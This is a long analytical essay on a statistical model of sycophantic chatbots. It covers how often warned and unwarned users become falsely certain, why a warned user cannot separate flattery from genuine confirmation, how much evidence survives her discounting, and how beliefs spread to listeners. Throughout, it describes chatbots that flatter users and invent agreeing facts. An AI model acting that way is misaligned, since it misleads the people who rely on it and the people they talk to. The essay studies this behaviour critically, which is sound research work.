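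The standard example is a gambler who starts with £1, never borrows, makes only fair bets, and plans to go home on reaching £99. The gambler's average holding stays at £1 however the bets are arranged. If the plan succeeded in more than one case in 99, those successes alone would bring the average above £1. The chance of ever reaching £99 is therefore at most 1 in 99.

A user who is 99 percent sure of the false answer has odds of 99 to 1 on it. She starts at 1 to 1 and plays a fair game, so her chance of ever reaching those odds is at most 1/99, or 1.01 percent. This limit follows from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) state the general form in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*: the probability that a quantity like the user's odds ever reaches c is at most 1/c.

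Statisticians know this limit as a guarantee against misleading evidence. Richard Royall applied it to an unscrupulous researcher who keeps collecting data, hoping to support a favourite but false hypothesis by some chosen factor. Royall wrote that "the chances are good that he will be eternally frustrated", as quoted in *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018). The flattering chatbot has no favourite hypothesis, but the same limit applies when the user understands how it works.

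The unwarned user has no such protection, because she is mistaken about how the replies arise and her odds are no longer a fair game. When she is nearly certain of the false answer at π = 0.8, the next reply confirms it with probability 0.88. She still multiplies her odds by 1.5 for a confirmation and divides them by 1.5 otherwise, so they grow by 40 percent per round on average:

0.88 × 1.5 + 0.12 × (1 / 1.5) = 1.4

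A warning helps in the model because it makes the game fair again.

### A limit on the average

Because the model's warned user has to infer π, she calculates her odds by averaging over all the rates from 0 to 1. Her odds are then a fair game only for someone who also averages over all of them. At a particular rate, her picture of the chatbot is partly wrong, and her chance of becoming certain of a falsehood may be higher than 1 in 99. Polson and colleagues explain that, in general, a ratio that averages over several possibilities comes with a guarantee for the average, and that a guarantee for each possibility separately is a stronger claim that needs a different construction.

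The gap between the two kinds of guarantee can be large. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (Zhou and Ji, 2021) describes a drug trial that stops as soon as the data make it 95 percent probable that the drug works. If the drug has exactly no effect, researchers who look at the data once wrongly declare success 5 percent of the time, and researchers who look 1,000 times do so 39 percent of the time. Yet across many trials of drugs whose true effects vary as the researchers expected, the share of ineffective drugs that pass can't exceed 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3 percent, however often they look. With a 99 percent threshold, the limit is 0.01 / 0.99, which is the warned user's 1/99.

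The limit on the warned user's rate of catastrophic spirals applies to the average over all sycophancy rates (π) from 0 to 1, so a high rate at some values of π has to be balanced by a low rate at others. The rate declines above π = 0.6 and reaches zero at π = 1, which allows it to be higher at lower values of π. The limit alone would allow an average of 2.5 percent between π = 0.1 and π = 0.5 if nobody spiralled outside that range. The simulated rates are well below that, at no more than 1.5 percent.

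The average is also lower than 1 percent in practice. Zhou and Ji prove in a companion result that if a reasoner's assumptions match reality, at most 1 in 100 of those who become 99 percent sure are wrong. The model's two answers are symmetric, so for each warned user who becomes certain of the falsehood, at least 99 must become certain of the truth at some point in their conversations. But heavily flattered users seldom become certain of anything, and at π = 1 none do. If only half of all warned users ever became certain of the truth, the average rate of false certainty could be at most about half a percent.

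### How vulnerable is "vulnerable"?

Chandra and colleagues write that the warned user "remains vulnerable". This is correct in that flattery raises her risk above the impartial baseline at some sycophancy rates, but the risk is small. Her average risk is at most about 1 percent, close to the 0.8 percent maximum for an unwarned user talking to a chatbot that never flatters.

Part of the remaining risk also does not come from flattery. Someone who is rightly 99 percent sure of many things should expect to be wrong about one in a hundred of them. A warning could eliminate those errors only by stopping her from ever being 99 percent sure. Only the difference between the warned user's rate and her impartial baseline can be attributed to the chatbot's flattery. Both rates lie between 0 and 1.5 percent, so the difference must be smaller than 1.5 percentage points.

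The ceiling depends heavily on the threshold. By the same argument, the chance of ever being 95 percent sure of the false answer is at most 1/19, or about 5 percent, and the chance of ever being 90 percent sure is at most 1/9, or about 11 percent. People act on beliefs they hold with much less than 99 percent confidence. A parent who is 90 percent sure that a vaccine is dangerous will probably not have their child vaccinated. The low rates for warned users therefore show that near-certainty in a falsehood is rare, but milder error could still be common.

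These results also hold only for a user who correctly understands how the chatbot behaves. If the user is wrong about that, the odds no longer stay constant on average and the ceiling no longer applies, as with the unwarned user.

### Counting users who later recover

The rate of catastrophic spirals includes users who later recover. A user whose confidence in the falsehood passes 99 percent in round 40 still counts, even if it is back at 50 percent by round 100.

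An unwarned user can recover like this with an impartial chatbot. If she has only just passed the threshold, a single reply for the truth takes her back below it, to 98.9 percent. Six replies in ten favour the truth, so the false answer's lead of twelve replies shrinks by one every five rounds on average, and she needs about sixty rounds to return to even odds. If she passed the threshold early, she may well finish the conversation undecided or leaning towards the truth.

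The choice of measure especially affects the baseline. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) explains that, in general, as data accumulate, the chance of ever having seen strongly misleading evidence stays below a fixed bound however many times one looks, while the chance of seeing it at a single late look shrinks towards zero. Counting only users who were still certain at the end would therefore lower the baseline, and probably the rates for flattered users too.

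Counting every user who becomes certain of the falsehood, even briefly, makes sense because a user may act on the belief before losing it, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment. But "delusional spiral" also suggests a belief that lasts, and the measure counts a user who was certain for one round the same as one who was certain for sixty.

### Why such small differences are significant

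Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point can be statistically significant here because there are so many conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5 percent of warned users spiral with an impartial chatbot and 0.8 percent with a flattering one. In 10,000 conversations with each, about 50 users would spiral with the impartial chatbot and 80 with the flattering one. Chance alone would make the gap between those counts vary by about 11 (the square root of 50 + 80) between runs of the simulation. A gap of 30 is more than two and a half times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

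With 1,000 conversations each, the same rates would give about 5 spirals for one chatbot and 8 for the other. Chance would typically make that gap vary by between three and four spirals, so the difference between the chatbots would not be detectable. With a million conversations each, a difference as small as 0.03 percentage points would be significant. The researchers can detect as small an effect as they like by simulating more conversations, so a significant result shows that the effect is probably real but not whether it matters.

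All the comparisons also use the same baseline. If the impartial run by chance produced too few spirals, every flattering chatbot would look slightly worse than it is. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the spiral rate exceeded the baseline at five settings in a row, but it makes the exact point where significance ends less informative. The spiral rate is significantly above the baseline at π = 0.5 and not at higher values of π, but this doesn't mean that flattery becomes harmless between 0.5 and 0.6.

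### Does it matter at the scale of a billion users?

Chandra and colleagues argue that the remaining risk matters even if it is small, because a very slight increase in risk can be dangerous when enough people are exposed to it. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people."

The simulated rates can't meaningfully be multiplied by a count of users, as the results for unwarned users show. According to Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. At π = 0.5, the low end of the rough range for current chatbots, about 30 percent of unwarned users in the model become certain of a falsehood, which would be 240 million people. OpenAI estimates that only about half a million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those signs are different from being 99 percent sure of a wrong answer,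 so the two figures need not match. But a gap of more than four hundredfold makes it hard to treat the model's rate as a forecast of how many people will be seriously deluded.

Even with an impartial chatbot, at most 0.8 percent of unwarned users become certain of a falsehood in the model's baseline. Multiplied by a billion users, that would be up to 8 million people, all misled by bad luck without any flattery.

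The rates are so high because they describe one demanding situation. The simulated user starts with no view, discusses a single question for 100 rounds, hears evidence that points the wrong way four times in ten, and consults nobody else. Most people who ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet or plan a meal never face anything like this situation. Others may face something like it repeatedly, with a new chance of error on each question. The simulation can't show how many people are in each group.

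The rates apply, if at all, to people who hold such conversations. Among a million of them at π = 0.5, about 300,000 would become certain of the falsehood without a warning, and fewer than 15,000 would with one. Anyone who cites the number of remaining cases as an argument against warnings should also count the 285,000 or more that warnings prevent.

Altman's point about severity is still fair. If the outcome is a death or a broken family, a risk of one in a thousand is not negligible for a product that hundreds of millions of people use. But the number of extra cases flattery causes among warned users depends on how many of them have conversations like the simulated one. If the excess over the impartial baseline were 0.3 percentage points, a million extra cases would require more than 330 million such conversations.

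## Why a warned user cannot tell flattery from confirmation

A warned user rarely becomes certain of a falsehood, but it is puzzling that flattery raises her risk at all. Chandra and colleagues see good reason to expect her to notice the flattery and discount it. That might leave her unsure whether vaccines are safe, but not convinced that they are dangerous.

This argument assumes that the warned user knows the chatbot's rule, can detect flattery, and can correct for it. In the model, she knows the rule by definition, except for the value of π. Detecting flattery is harder because she sees only that the chatbot agrees, and it may agree because it is flattering her or because she is right and the facts support her. To work out how much of the agreement is flattery, she would need to know how often the facts support her. That depends on whether she is right, which is the question she brought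 to the chatbot. Correcting for flattery has the same problem, because how much she should discount a reply depends on how much flattery she thinks there is.

### One agreement rate, two explanations

Suppose that a user says in every round that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot agrees 70 percent of the time. If vaccines really are dangerous, a hallucinating sycophant agrees with probability 0.6 + 0.4π, which is 0.7 when π is 0.25. If they are safe, it agrees with probability 0.4 + 0.6π, which is 0.7 when π is 0.5. So "I am right, and a quarter of the replies are flattery" predicts exactly the same pattern of replies as "I am wrong, and half of them are". (This calculation and the other worked examples below follow from the paper's definitions, but the paper does not present them.)

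The table shows how strongly a perfect reasoner would believe "dangerous" after such a conversation, depending on what she knows about the sycophancy rate.

| What she hears | Knows that π = 0.25 | Knows that π = 0.5 | Has to infer π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 agreements in 10 rounds | 62% | 43% | 52% |
| 70 agreements in 100 rounds | 99% | 6% | 59% |

After a hundred rounds, a user who knows that π is 0.25 can be almost sure she is right, and a user who knows that π is 0.5 can be almost sure she is wrong. The warned user, who does not know π, ends up with a belief close to the one she started with.

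More rounds would hardly change her belief. Before the conversation she thinks every value of π equally likely. If she is right, the agreement rate could therefore lie anywhere from 60 to 100 percent, with equal probability throughout that range. If she is wrong, it could lie anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. The first range is 40 points wide and the second 60, so any particular rate above 60 percent is 1.5 times as probable if she is right:

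(1 / 0.4) / (1 / 0.6) = 1.5

As the rounds accumulate, her odds approach a limit of 3 to 2, a belief of 60 percent. The limit is the same whether the chatbot agrees 70 percent of the time, 95 percent of the time, or every time.

An agreement rate below 60 percent is more useful, because it is only possible if the user is wrong. If the chatbot's sycophancy rate, π, is less than one third, a user who keeps voicing the false view will eventually find out, because agreement will settle below 60 percent. If π is above one third, she will never find out by repeating herself. A user who keeps voicing the true view is no better placed, because her agreement rate will not settle below 60 percent at any value of π.

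A warned user's estimate of how often the chatbot flatters her also depends on how sure she is of her opinion. When the real sycophancy rate, π, is 0.5, a user convinced of the false view sees the chatbot agree 70 percent of the time and infers a rate of only 0.25. When π is 0.4, she infers 0.1. So the users who most need to discount the chatbot's agreement also have, given their beliefs, the strongest grounds for thinking it rarely flatters them.

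Researchers who measure sycophancy face a similar ambiguity, because a chatbot that changes its answer after hearing a user's opinion may be flattering the user or responding sensibly to new information. *BASIL* (2025) treats separating the two as a central difficulty of the field. It proposes a measure of sycophancy that controls for the rational response to evidence, but a user in the middle of a conversation has no such measure.

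*The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) finds a related problem among people who pass messages to one another. Even perfect reasoners who start from the same assumptions can reach different beliefs if they can't distinguish noise in the messages from information about the world. The paper considers two remedies, eliminating the noise or teaching people how much of it there is. A user warned that the chatbot may flatter is still in the last column of the table, and a trustworthy figure for π would move her into one of the others.

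### Judging a source by what it says

In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) distinguish two ways of judging a source by its reports. One is to compare past reports with known outcomes, as one can check a pregnancy test against later pregnancies. If the outcomes are unknown, one can only judge how well the reports fit what one already believes. Someone who doubts that vaccines cause autism, and hears a distant acquaintance claim that they do, will probably trust the acquaintance a little less but also doubt the claim a little less. The paper cites experiments in which people do something like this.

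The warned user can use only the second method. Nobody ever tells her whether vaccines are safe, so she can't check the chatbot's replies against the correct answer.

How well the second method works depends on the kind of unreliability she has in mind. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, consider a scientist whose instrument is either perfectly reliable or no better than a randomiser. They prove that a second positive report from the same instrument always adds support to the hypothesis. Consistency is a sign of reliability because a randomiser would tend to give conflicting reports eventually. Suppose the instrument reports directly on a hypothesis with a prior probability of 50 percent, is equally likely to be reliable or random, and gives a positive report half the time if random. Five positive reports in a row then raise the hypothesis's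 probability to 97 percent.

This inference fails with a sycophant, because flattery is consistent as long as the user keeps the same opinion. After five agreements with the same opinion, the warned user reaches only 59 percent. Batista and Griffiths call the effect on a user who trusts such replies an "illusion of confirmation". The warned user avoids most of the illusion, but she does so by treating genuine confirmation almost as sceptically as flattery.

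In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) simulated reasoners who did not know the quality of their evidence, and found that under some conditions no strategy for estimating that quality helped. Merdes and colleagues extended these simulations with reasoners who each received ten reports from one source and revised their trust in it as they went. On average, these reasoners were hardly more accurate than one who kept her trust fixed at about two thirds. They also failed to recognise a consistently wrong source, because they began by trusting it slightly and then took its consistency as a reason to trust it more.

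The warned user has some advantages over those simulated reasoners. She knows exactly what the two kinds of reply look like. She also tracks every combination of answer and sycophancy rate, whereas they revised the two estimates separately after each report and so gave some reports the wrong weight. Most importantly, her source reacts to what she says, and she doesn't always say the same thing. The pessimistic findings of Merdes and colleagues therefore apply to her most directly when she has stopped changing her mind.

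### When the meaning of the evidence is uncertain

Economists call this an identification problem because two different states of the world would produce the same evidence, however much one collects. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study it in a setting close to the one-sided conversation. A reasoner watches a long series of signals, each *a* or *b*, and wants to know whether the world is in state A or state B. In the textbook case, she knows how often *a* occurs in each state, so she can infer the state from the long-run frequency. If she is unsure of those rates, and the same frequency could occur in either state, she still doesn't know the state even after learning the frequency perfectly.

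In one of their examples, inspectors look for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites looks like proof. But if the inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they should begin to suspect their instruments. Similarly, when a chatbot keeps agreeing with a warned user, its agreement is, beyond some point, mostly evidence about the chatbot.

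Her final belief in such cases depends on what she assumed before she started. Suppose two users have the same endless conversation, in which the user always says that vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot agrees 70 percent of the time. The first user expected little flattery and gave each value of π a weight proportional to 1 − π, while the second expected a lot and gave it a weight proportional to π. The first ends up 69 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous and the second 43 percent sure. Both reasoned perfectly from the same replies, so more conversation of the same kind will not bring their beliefs closer.

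Acemoglu and colleagues prove a stronger result about such disagreements. For any textbook case, they can construct an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty about the signals that leaves two people with substantially different beliefs in the long run, even though each was nearly certain of learning the truth. This shows that being almost sure how a source works can have very different consequences from being completely sure. The result concerns disagreement between people, however, so it doesn't show that a single warned user will usually go wrong.

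### What gives the flattery away

The warned user in the simulations has a way out of the one-sided conversation. At 60 percent confidence in "dangerous", for example, she still says "safe" in four rounds out of ten. This lets her compare how often the chatbot agrees with each opinion. Flattery supports both equally, while impartial replies support the true one more. The chatbot therefore agrees with the true view more often than with the false one, by

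(0.6 + 0.4π) − (0.4 + 0.6π) = 0.2 × (1 − π)

This gap distinguishes being right from being flattered. The next table shows its size and how easily random variation can obscure it for a user who voices each view 50 times.

| Sycophancy rate π | Agreement with the true view | Agreement with the false view | Expected lead of the true view, in agreements | Typical chance variation in that lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
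| 0 | 60% | 40% | 10 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% | 8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 70% | 5 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 92% | 88% | 2 | 3.0 |

With an impartial chatbot, the expected lead is twice the typical variation. At π = 0.5, the lead is barely larger than the variation, and at π = 0.8 it is smaller. A user can therefore know that the chatbot is sycophantic and still be unable to tell which of her opinions the facts support.

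An even split between the two views is also the most favourable case for this comparison. As she grows more confident in one view, she voices the other less often and the comparison becomes less reliable. At 90 percent confidence in the false answer, she voices the true one about ten times in a hundred rounds. If π is 0.5, the ten-point gap between the two agreement rates is then smaller than its typical chance variation of 14 points. At 99 percent confidence, she voices the true view about once in a hundred rounds, and she can learn almost nothing about an agreement rate from a single reply.

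The user could keep making the comparison by deliberately arguing both sides, whatever she believed. The model doesn't allow this. Its user understands the chatbot perfectly but never experiments on it.

### Bad luck and slow correction

Flattery alone can't make the warned user certain of a falsehood. She can become more than 60 percent confident in the false answer only if she has at some point voiced the true answer and the chatbot has contradicted it. Each contradiction is an honest reply that reports a misleading fact, such as a real but unrepresentative allergic reaction.

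If the chatbot has contradicted the true view *m* times, the warned user's odds on the false answer can't exceed 1.5^(2m + 1), no matter how often it has agreed with the false view.

| Honest contradictions of the true view | Highest possible belief in the false answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 98.9% |
| 6 | 99.5% |

A catastrophic spiral therefore requires at least six replies that contradict the true view. Six would be enough if, for example, the user voiced the true view six times and heard a contradiction each time, and voiced the false view ten times and heard agreement each time. Those sixteen replies would make her 99.1 percent confident in the false view. Normally the chatbot would agree with the true view most of the time, and she would then need more bad luck to reach the same confidence.

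Once chance has led a user to a false belief, flattery helps to preserve it. A user who is nearly certain of the false answer voices it in almost every round. An impartial chatbot would contradict her 60 percent of the time, but at π = 0.5 she is contradicted only 30 percent of the time. The chatbot's agreement in the other rounds looks much like what she would expect if she were right and the chatbot flattered her less. She still receives evidence that could correct her, but more slowly.

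In the simulations, Chandra and colleagues found extra spirals when the sycophancy rate π was between 0.1 and 0.5. This extra risk is probably due in part to the user having to infer π, because slow correction can't fully explain it. If she knew π, flattery would slow the growth of a false belief as well as its decline, and her chance of ever reaching 99 percent confidence in the false answer would stay within the limit of 1 in 99 at every sycophancy rate. When she has to infer π, a run of misleading honest replies gives her the wrong idea about both vaccines and the chatbot, and each error makes the other look reasonable.

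The need for bad luck also helps explain why her risk falls again at high sycophancy rates. When she voices the true view, the chance of a contradiction is 0.4 × (1 − π), which is 28 percent at π = 0.3 but only 8 percent at π = 0.8. A chatbot that nearly always flatters gives her too few honest replies for a misleading run to build up.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare the warned user's situation to Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how one person can influence another who reasons perfectly and knows what the first is doing. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, introduce it with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty,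 and chooses how to investigate, but must by law report the full result. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation reveals the truth, she convicts the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When it implicates someone, the judge correctly concludes that the chance of guilt is 50 percent, and convicts. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 percent are guilty.

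The judge has made no mistake. Rational updating requires only that her beliefs average out to where they started, and they do. She believes the chance of guilt is 50 percent in 60 percent of cases and zero in the other 40 percent, for an average of 30 percent. The prosecutor keeps that average the same but designs the investigation so that, in as many cases as possible, her belief is just high enough for her to convict. The investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate, since she is right in 70 cases out of 100 and would be right just as often if she acquitted everyone.

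The analogy is a sound reply to the idea that understanding a source makes a person immune to it. Knowing the source's method keeps a person's beliefs right on average, but it doesn't determine how often those beliefs reach a given level of confidence. Chandra and colleagues therefore have good reason to say that a chatbot can make users falsely certain more often, even when they know how it behaves.

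The chatbot differs from the prosecutor in other respects. It has no fixed aim, as the researchers point out, and it doesn't commit to a plan. Kamenica and Gentzkow stress that their prosecutor can't distort or conceal a result once it is known, whereas the hallucinating sycophant selects whether to report a fact or invent one with the facts already available to it. The judge also knows every probability in the investigation, while the warned user has to guess the most important one.

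The prosecutor can also gain more when the judge demands less certainty. If the judge convicted only when she was 99 percent sure of guilt, the prosecutor could obtain at most 30.3 convictions per 100 defendants (0.3 / 0.99), compared with 30 from revealing the truth. The doubling of convictions in the original example therefore exaggerates what flattery could do to a warned user at the 99 percent threshold. Someone who acts at 50 or 60 percent confidence is much easier to influence.

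Some other economic models are closer to the chatbot. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a firm bases its investment on a central bank's report. With some probability the report is the official one, and otherwise a political leader has dictated it. The firm can't tell which report it has received, just as the warned user can't tell whether an agreeing reply is impartial. But the leader, like the prosecutor, chooses messages to influence a decision.

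*Playing games with knowledge* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) instead treats the conversation as "cheap talk", the economists' term for messages that can be sent without penalty. This drops the unrealistic commitment to an investigation. It also shows that, while the user can't tell whether the chatbot agrees because she is right, the chatbot can't tell whether she wants to know the truth. Suppose two people tell a chatbot that they think a neighbour is watching them. One wants help working out whether it is true, and the other is already convinced and wants support. The chatbot receives the same words from both, and if it flatters, it encourages both. The framework only partly fits the sycophant of Chandra and colleagues, because that sycophant follows a fixed rule and never adapts to a user who distrusts it.

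### Does she find the truth in the end?

A natural objection from statistics is that the warned user's false certainty cannot last. The user's picture of the chatbot is correct except for one unknown number, and some replies carry real information whenever π is below 1. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a classic claim by the statistician Leonard Savage that a Bayesian who gives the truth some chance will eventually learn it if the signals are informative.

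The objection is correct for the model. Her odds on the false answer are a fair game when averaged over the possible sycophancy rates, and a fair game that can't go below zero doesn't run off to infinity. Her belief in the true answer therefore never dwindles away completely, and she keeps voicing it now and then. With unlimited rounds, "now and then" is often enough to reveal how frequently the chatbot agrees with it. If she remained undecided, she would also keep voicing the false answer, would learn both agreement rates, and would see which was higher. So she must end up believing the truth. (Strictly, this argument allows exceptions at particular values of π, but the exceptions have a combined probability of zero.)

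When π is above 1/6, some unwarned users settle on the falsehood permanently, and further conversation only makes them surer. A warned user may also reach 99 percent confidence in the falsehood, but only temporarily.

The objection doesn't overturn the finding, which also covers users who are only briefly certain. Convergence on the truth can take much longer than the 100 rounds of a simulated conversation. A user who knows the chatbot is impartial needs 60 rounds on average to become 99 percent sure of the truth. When the chatbot is sycophantic half the time (π = 0.5), even a user who knows that rate needs about 180.

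Convergence also depends on her being sure that most facts favour the truth, though she doesn't need to know that exactly 60 percent do. If the share were *r*, the gap between the two agreement rates would be (2r − 1) × (1 − π), and the true view would have the higher rate whenever *r* was above one half. But a user who suspects that most published facts about vaccines are fabricated thinks that *r* may be below one half. For her, the same gap could mean that vaccines are safe or that most of the published facts are fabricated. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for doubt about the direction of the evidence as well as its strength, and a reasoner with such doubt never fully learns the truth. Chandra and colleagues give their warned user no such doubt, so she can learn the truth through unlimited conversation, while a more suspicious person could not.

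## Why discounting leaves the user short of the truth

A warning could keep a user from becoming certain of something false, and it could help her find out what is true. The rate of catastrophic spirals measures only the first of these. A user who ignored everything the chatbot told her would never spiral, but she would also never learn whether vaccines are safe.

Beaumaster and Schrater found this problem when they tested safeguards on a version of the same model. One of their programs estimated each user's risk of spiralling and kept pulling her belief back towards 50 percent. It eliminated extreme beliefs, but they counted it as a failure because the average user finished at 50 percent and had learned nothing. They propose that researchers should report the average final belief alongside any spiral rate, and should distrust any safeguard that leaves that average between 45 and 55 percent.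 A warning about a very sycophantic chatbot would leave it in that range.

### What warned users learn on average

Chandra and colleagues plotted how warned users' beliefs develop, averaged over 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate. The average user gets some idea of her chatbot's sycophancy rate. If the rate is low, she also grows more confident of the truth about vaccines. If it is high, she discounts most of what she hears, and her confidence stays close to 50 percent.

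Discounting removes bad evidence without supplying good evidence. A juror who realises that a witness is unreliable still doesn't know what happened.

An average of 50 percent can reflect very different outcomes. Unwarned users at π = 1 average 50 percent because half of them are certain of the truth and half are certain of the falsehood. Warned users average 50 percent because they are undecided. The test that Beaumaster and Schrater propose gives the same result for both groups, so it is only useful alongside the spiral rate.

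The number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used also shows that people can lose false confidence without finding the truth. Participants whose AI agent set out to contradict their guesses lost an average of 21 points of confidence out of 100, yet only about one in seven found the rule. Those who saw random examples lost 57 points, and almost three in ten found it. None of the agents was meant to show false examples. The confirming agent did harm by leaving out examples that would have conflicted with the participant's guess, and a participant who trusted that agent less would still not have seen them.

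### How much evidence is left

The paper does not calculate how much good evidence a sycophantic chatbot still provides, but the model's definitions allow it. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and their average per reply therefore measures how quickly a perfect reasoner moves towards the truth.

With an impartial chatbot, whose replies favour the truth six times in ten, the average evidence per reply (using natural logarithms) is

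0.6 × ln 1.5 − 0.4 × ln 1.5 = 0.081

Now suppose that π is 0.5, that the user knows this, and that she has just voiced the true view. The chatbot agrees with probability 0.8 and disagrees with probability 0.2. After the discounting described earlier, the average is

0.8 × ln (0.8 / 0.7) + 0.2 × ln (0.2 / 0.3) = 0.026

If she has voiced the false view, the same calculation gives 0.028. The figure is slightly higher because she is then more likely to hear a contradiction, which she doesn't need to discount.

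| Sycophancy rate π | Impartial replies in 100 | Average evidence per reply | Number of replies from an impartial chatbot that would be worth as much as these 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.081 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 0.053 to 0.055 | 65 to 68 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.026 to 0.028 | 32 to 35 |
| 0.8 | 20 | about 0.009 | 10 to 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At π = 0.5, the user needs about three times as many replies to reach the same confidence as she would with an impartial chatbot. She takes about 180 rounds on average to become 99 percent confident in the truth. At π = 0.8, she takes more than 500.

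The table also shows two separate losses. At π = 0.5, half of the 100 replies are flattery and carry no information about vaccines. The other 50 are impartial, but the user learns only as much from the whole conversation as she would from 32 to 35 impartial replies, because she can't tell which of the agreeing replies are flattery. Labeling every flattering reply correctly would recover the second loss, and she would learn as much as she would from 50 impartial replies. It would not recover the first loss, because the chatbot never passed on the facts that the flattery replaced.

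Discounting is still the best use the user can make of what the chatbot tells her. After 100 rounds at π = 0.5, nearly nine in ten warned users who know π lean towards the truth, compared with about seven in ten unwarned users. But most of these warned users are short of 99 percent confidence, while most unwarned users are certain of one answer or the other. The warned user in the simulations also has to infer π, so she learns more slowly than these figures suggest.

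How much this matters depends on where the user starts, because a user who discounts everything keeps the belief she had before. The simulated user begins at 50 percent. A parent who is that unsure about a vaccine still has to decide whether to book the appointment, and a chatbot that leaves the parent at 50 percent hasn't helped. Someone who starts out thinking it very unlikely that the world is a simulation is better off, because a warning that keeps her from changing her mind leaves her with a sensible belief. Preventing false certainty may be most of what a warning needs to do for the outlandish beliefs in the reported cases of delusional spiraling, but for ordinary questions about health or money, the user also needs help finding the truth.

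### The person she talks to next

Konigsberg adds a listener to the model to see what happens when the user leaves the chatbot and talks to somebody else. The user spends 50 rounds with the chatbot and then 10 with the listener, who trusts her and knows nothing about the chatbot.

In each of those 10 rounds, the user reports the kind of fact her beliefs lead her to expect. Her report favours the truth with probability 0.6 if she is certain of the truth, 0.5 if she is undecided, and 0.4 if she is certain of the falsehood. The listener gives every report the full weight of a genuine observation, so each one multiplies or divides the listener's odds by 1.5.

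Konigsberg calls the result "contagion" and measures it as the fall in the listener's average belief in the truth, compared with a listener whose friend had talked to an impartial chatbot. He ran 120,465 simulated trials across all conditions.

Warned users protected themselves almost completely. Fewer than 0.2 percent of them were deluded at any sycophancy rate, while 44.5 percent of unwarned users were deluded at π = 0.8. But their listeners were hardly better off than the listeners of unwarned users:

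| Sycophancy rate π | Fall in the listener's belief after an unwarned user | Fall in the listener's belief after a warned user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0391 | 0.0357 |
| 0.8 | 0.0978 | 0.0944 |
| 1 | 0.1142 | 0.0983 |

A fall of 0.0944 means that the listener's average belief in the truth is 9.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been.

Konigsberg concludes that sycophancy is an externality, the economists' term for harm to people who took no part in causing it. A developer who tracks only how users fare will miss the harm to their friends and families, and so spend too little on preventing it. The total harm also grows with the number of people each user talks to. Because warnings reach the user but not her listeners, he argues for remedies that go beyond a single conversation, such as training chatbots not to flatter, slowing the spread of distorted claims, and making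 developers bear more of the social cost.

He explains the similar figures for warned and unwarned users by comparing two friends. One makes wild claims, which people learn to discount. The other hedges and sounds thoughtful, so people absorb her bias without noticing. He likens the warned user to someone who carries an infection without symptoms, and so considers her more dangerous to the people around her.

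His delusion rates are not directly comparable with those of Chandra and colleagues. He counted users who were at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood at the end of 50 rounds, whereas they counted users who reached that level at any point in 100 rounds. His measure therefore leaves out anyone who recovered and gives users less time to become that sure. He also ran only 800 to 1,500 trials for each setting with warned users, while they ran 10,000. The excess risk they found among warned users is too small to detect in samples of his size, so his near-zero rates neither confirm nor contradict it.

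### Contagion or missing knowledge?

A plainer explanation for the similar falls in the listeners' beliefs is that warned users of a sycophantic chatbot know less than users of an impartial one, so they can pass on less of the truth.

The clearest case is π = 1, where the chatbot gives the warned user no information, so her belief stays close to 50 percent. Her reports to the listener are then little better than coin flips, and a listener who starts at 50 percent will on average finish there too. Konigsberg's figures imply that the listener would have reached about 61 percent if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. He counts the difference as contagion, although the warned user has not moved the listener's average belief towards the falsehood.

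Someone who had never used a chatbot would score just as badly. She would also be undecided, her reports would be coin flips, and she would leave her listener at 50 percent on average. A suspicious listener who ignored the user would also stay at 50 percent, so the measured contagion would be the same even though the user had not influenced the listener.

The comparison of the two friends doesn't fit the model either. The listener hears only which answer each reported fact favours, not how confident the user is, and never discounts anyone. The listener therefore can't become more guarded because an unwarned user is certain, or less guarded because a warned user is moderate. The two groups have similar scores because the measure depends mainly on the user's average belief, which at π = 1 is 50 percent for both groups, for the different reasons given above. The remaining gap between 0.1142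 and 0.0983 must come from chance or from the comparison with an impartial chatbot, where a warned user also learns less because she has to work out that it is impartial.

A warning gives the listener some protection that the average does not show. The next table is derived from Konigsberg's definitions, for a listener who starts at 50 percent and hears ten reports.

| What the user believes | Listener's average belief in the truth | Listeners at least 90% sure of the falsehood |
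|---|---|---|
| Certain of the truth | 65% | 1.2% |
| Undecided | 50% | 5.5% |
| Equally likely to be certain of either answer | 50% | 9.0% |
| Certain of the falsehood | 35% | 16.7% |

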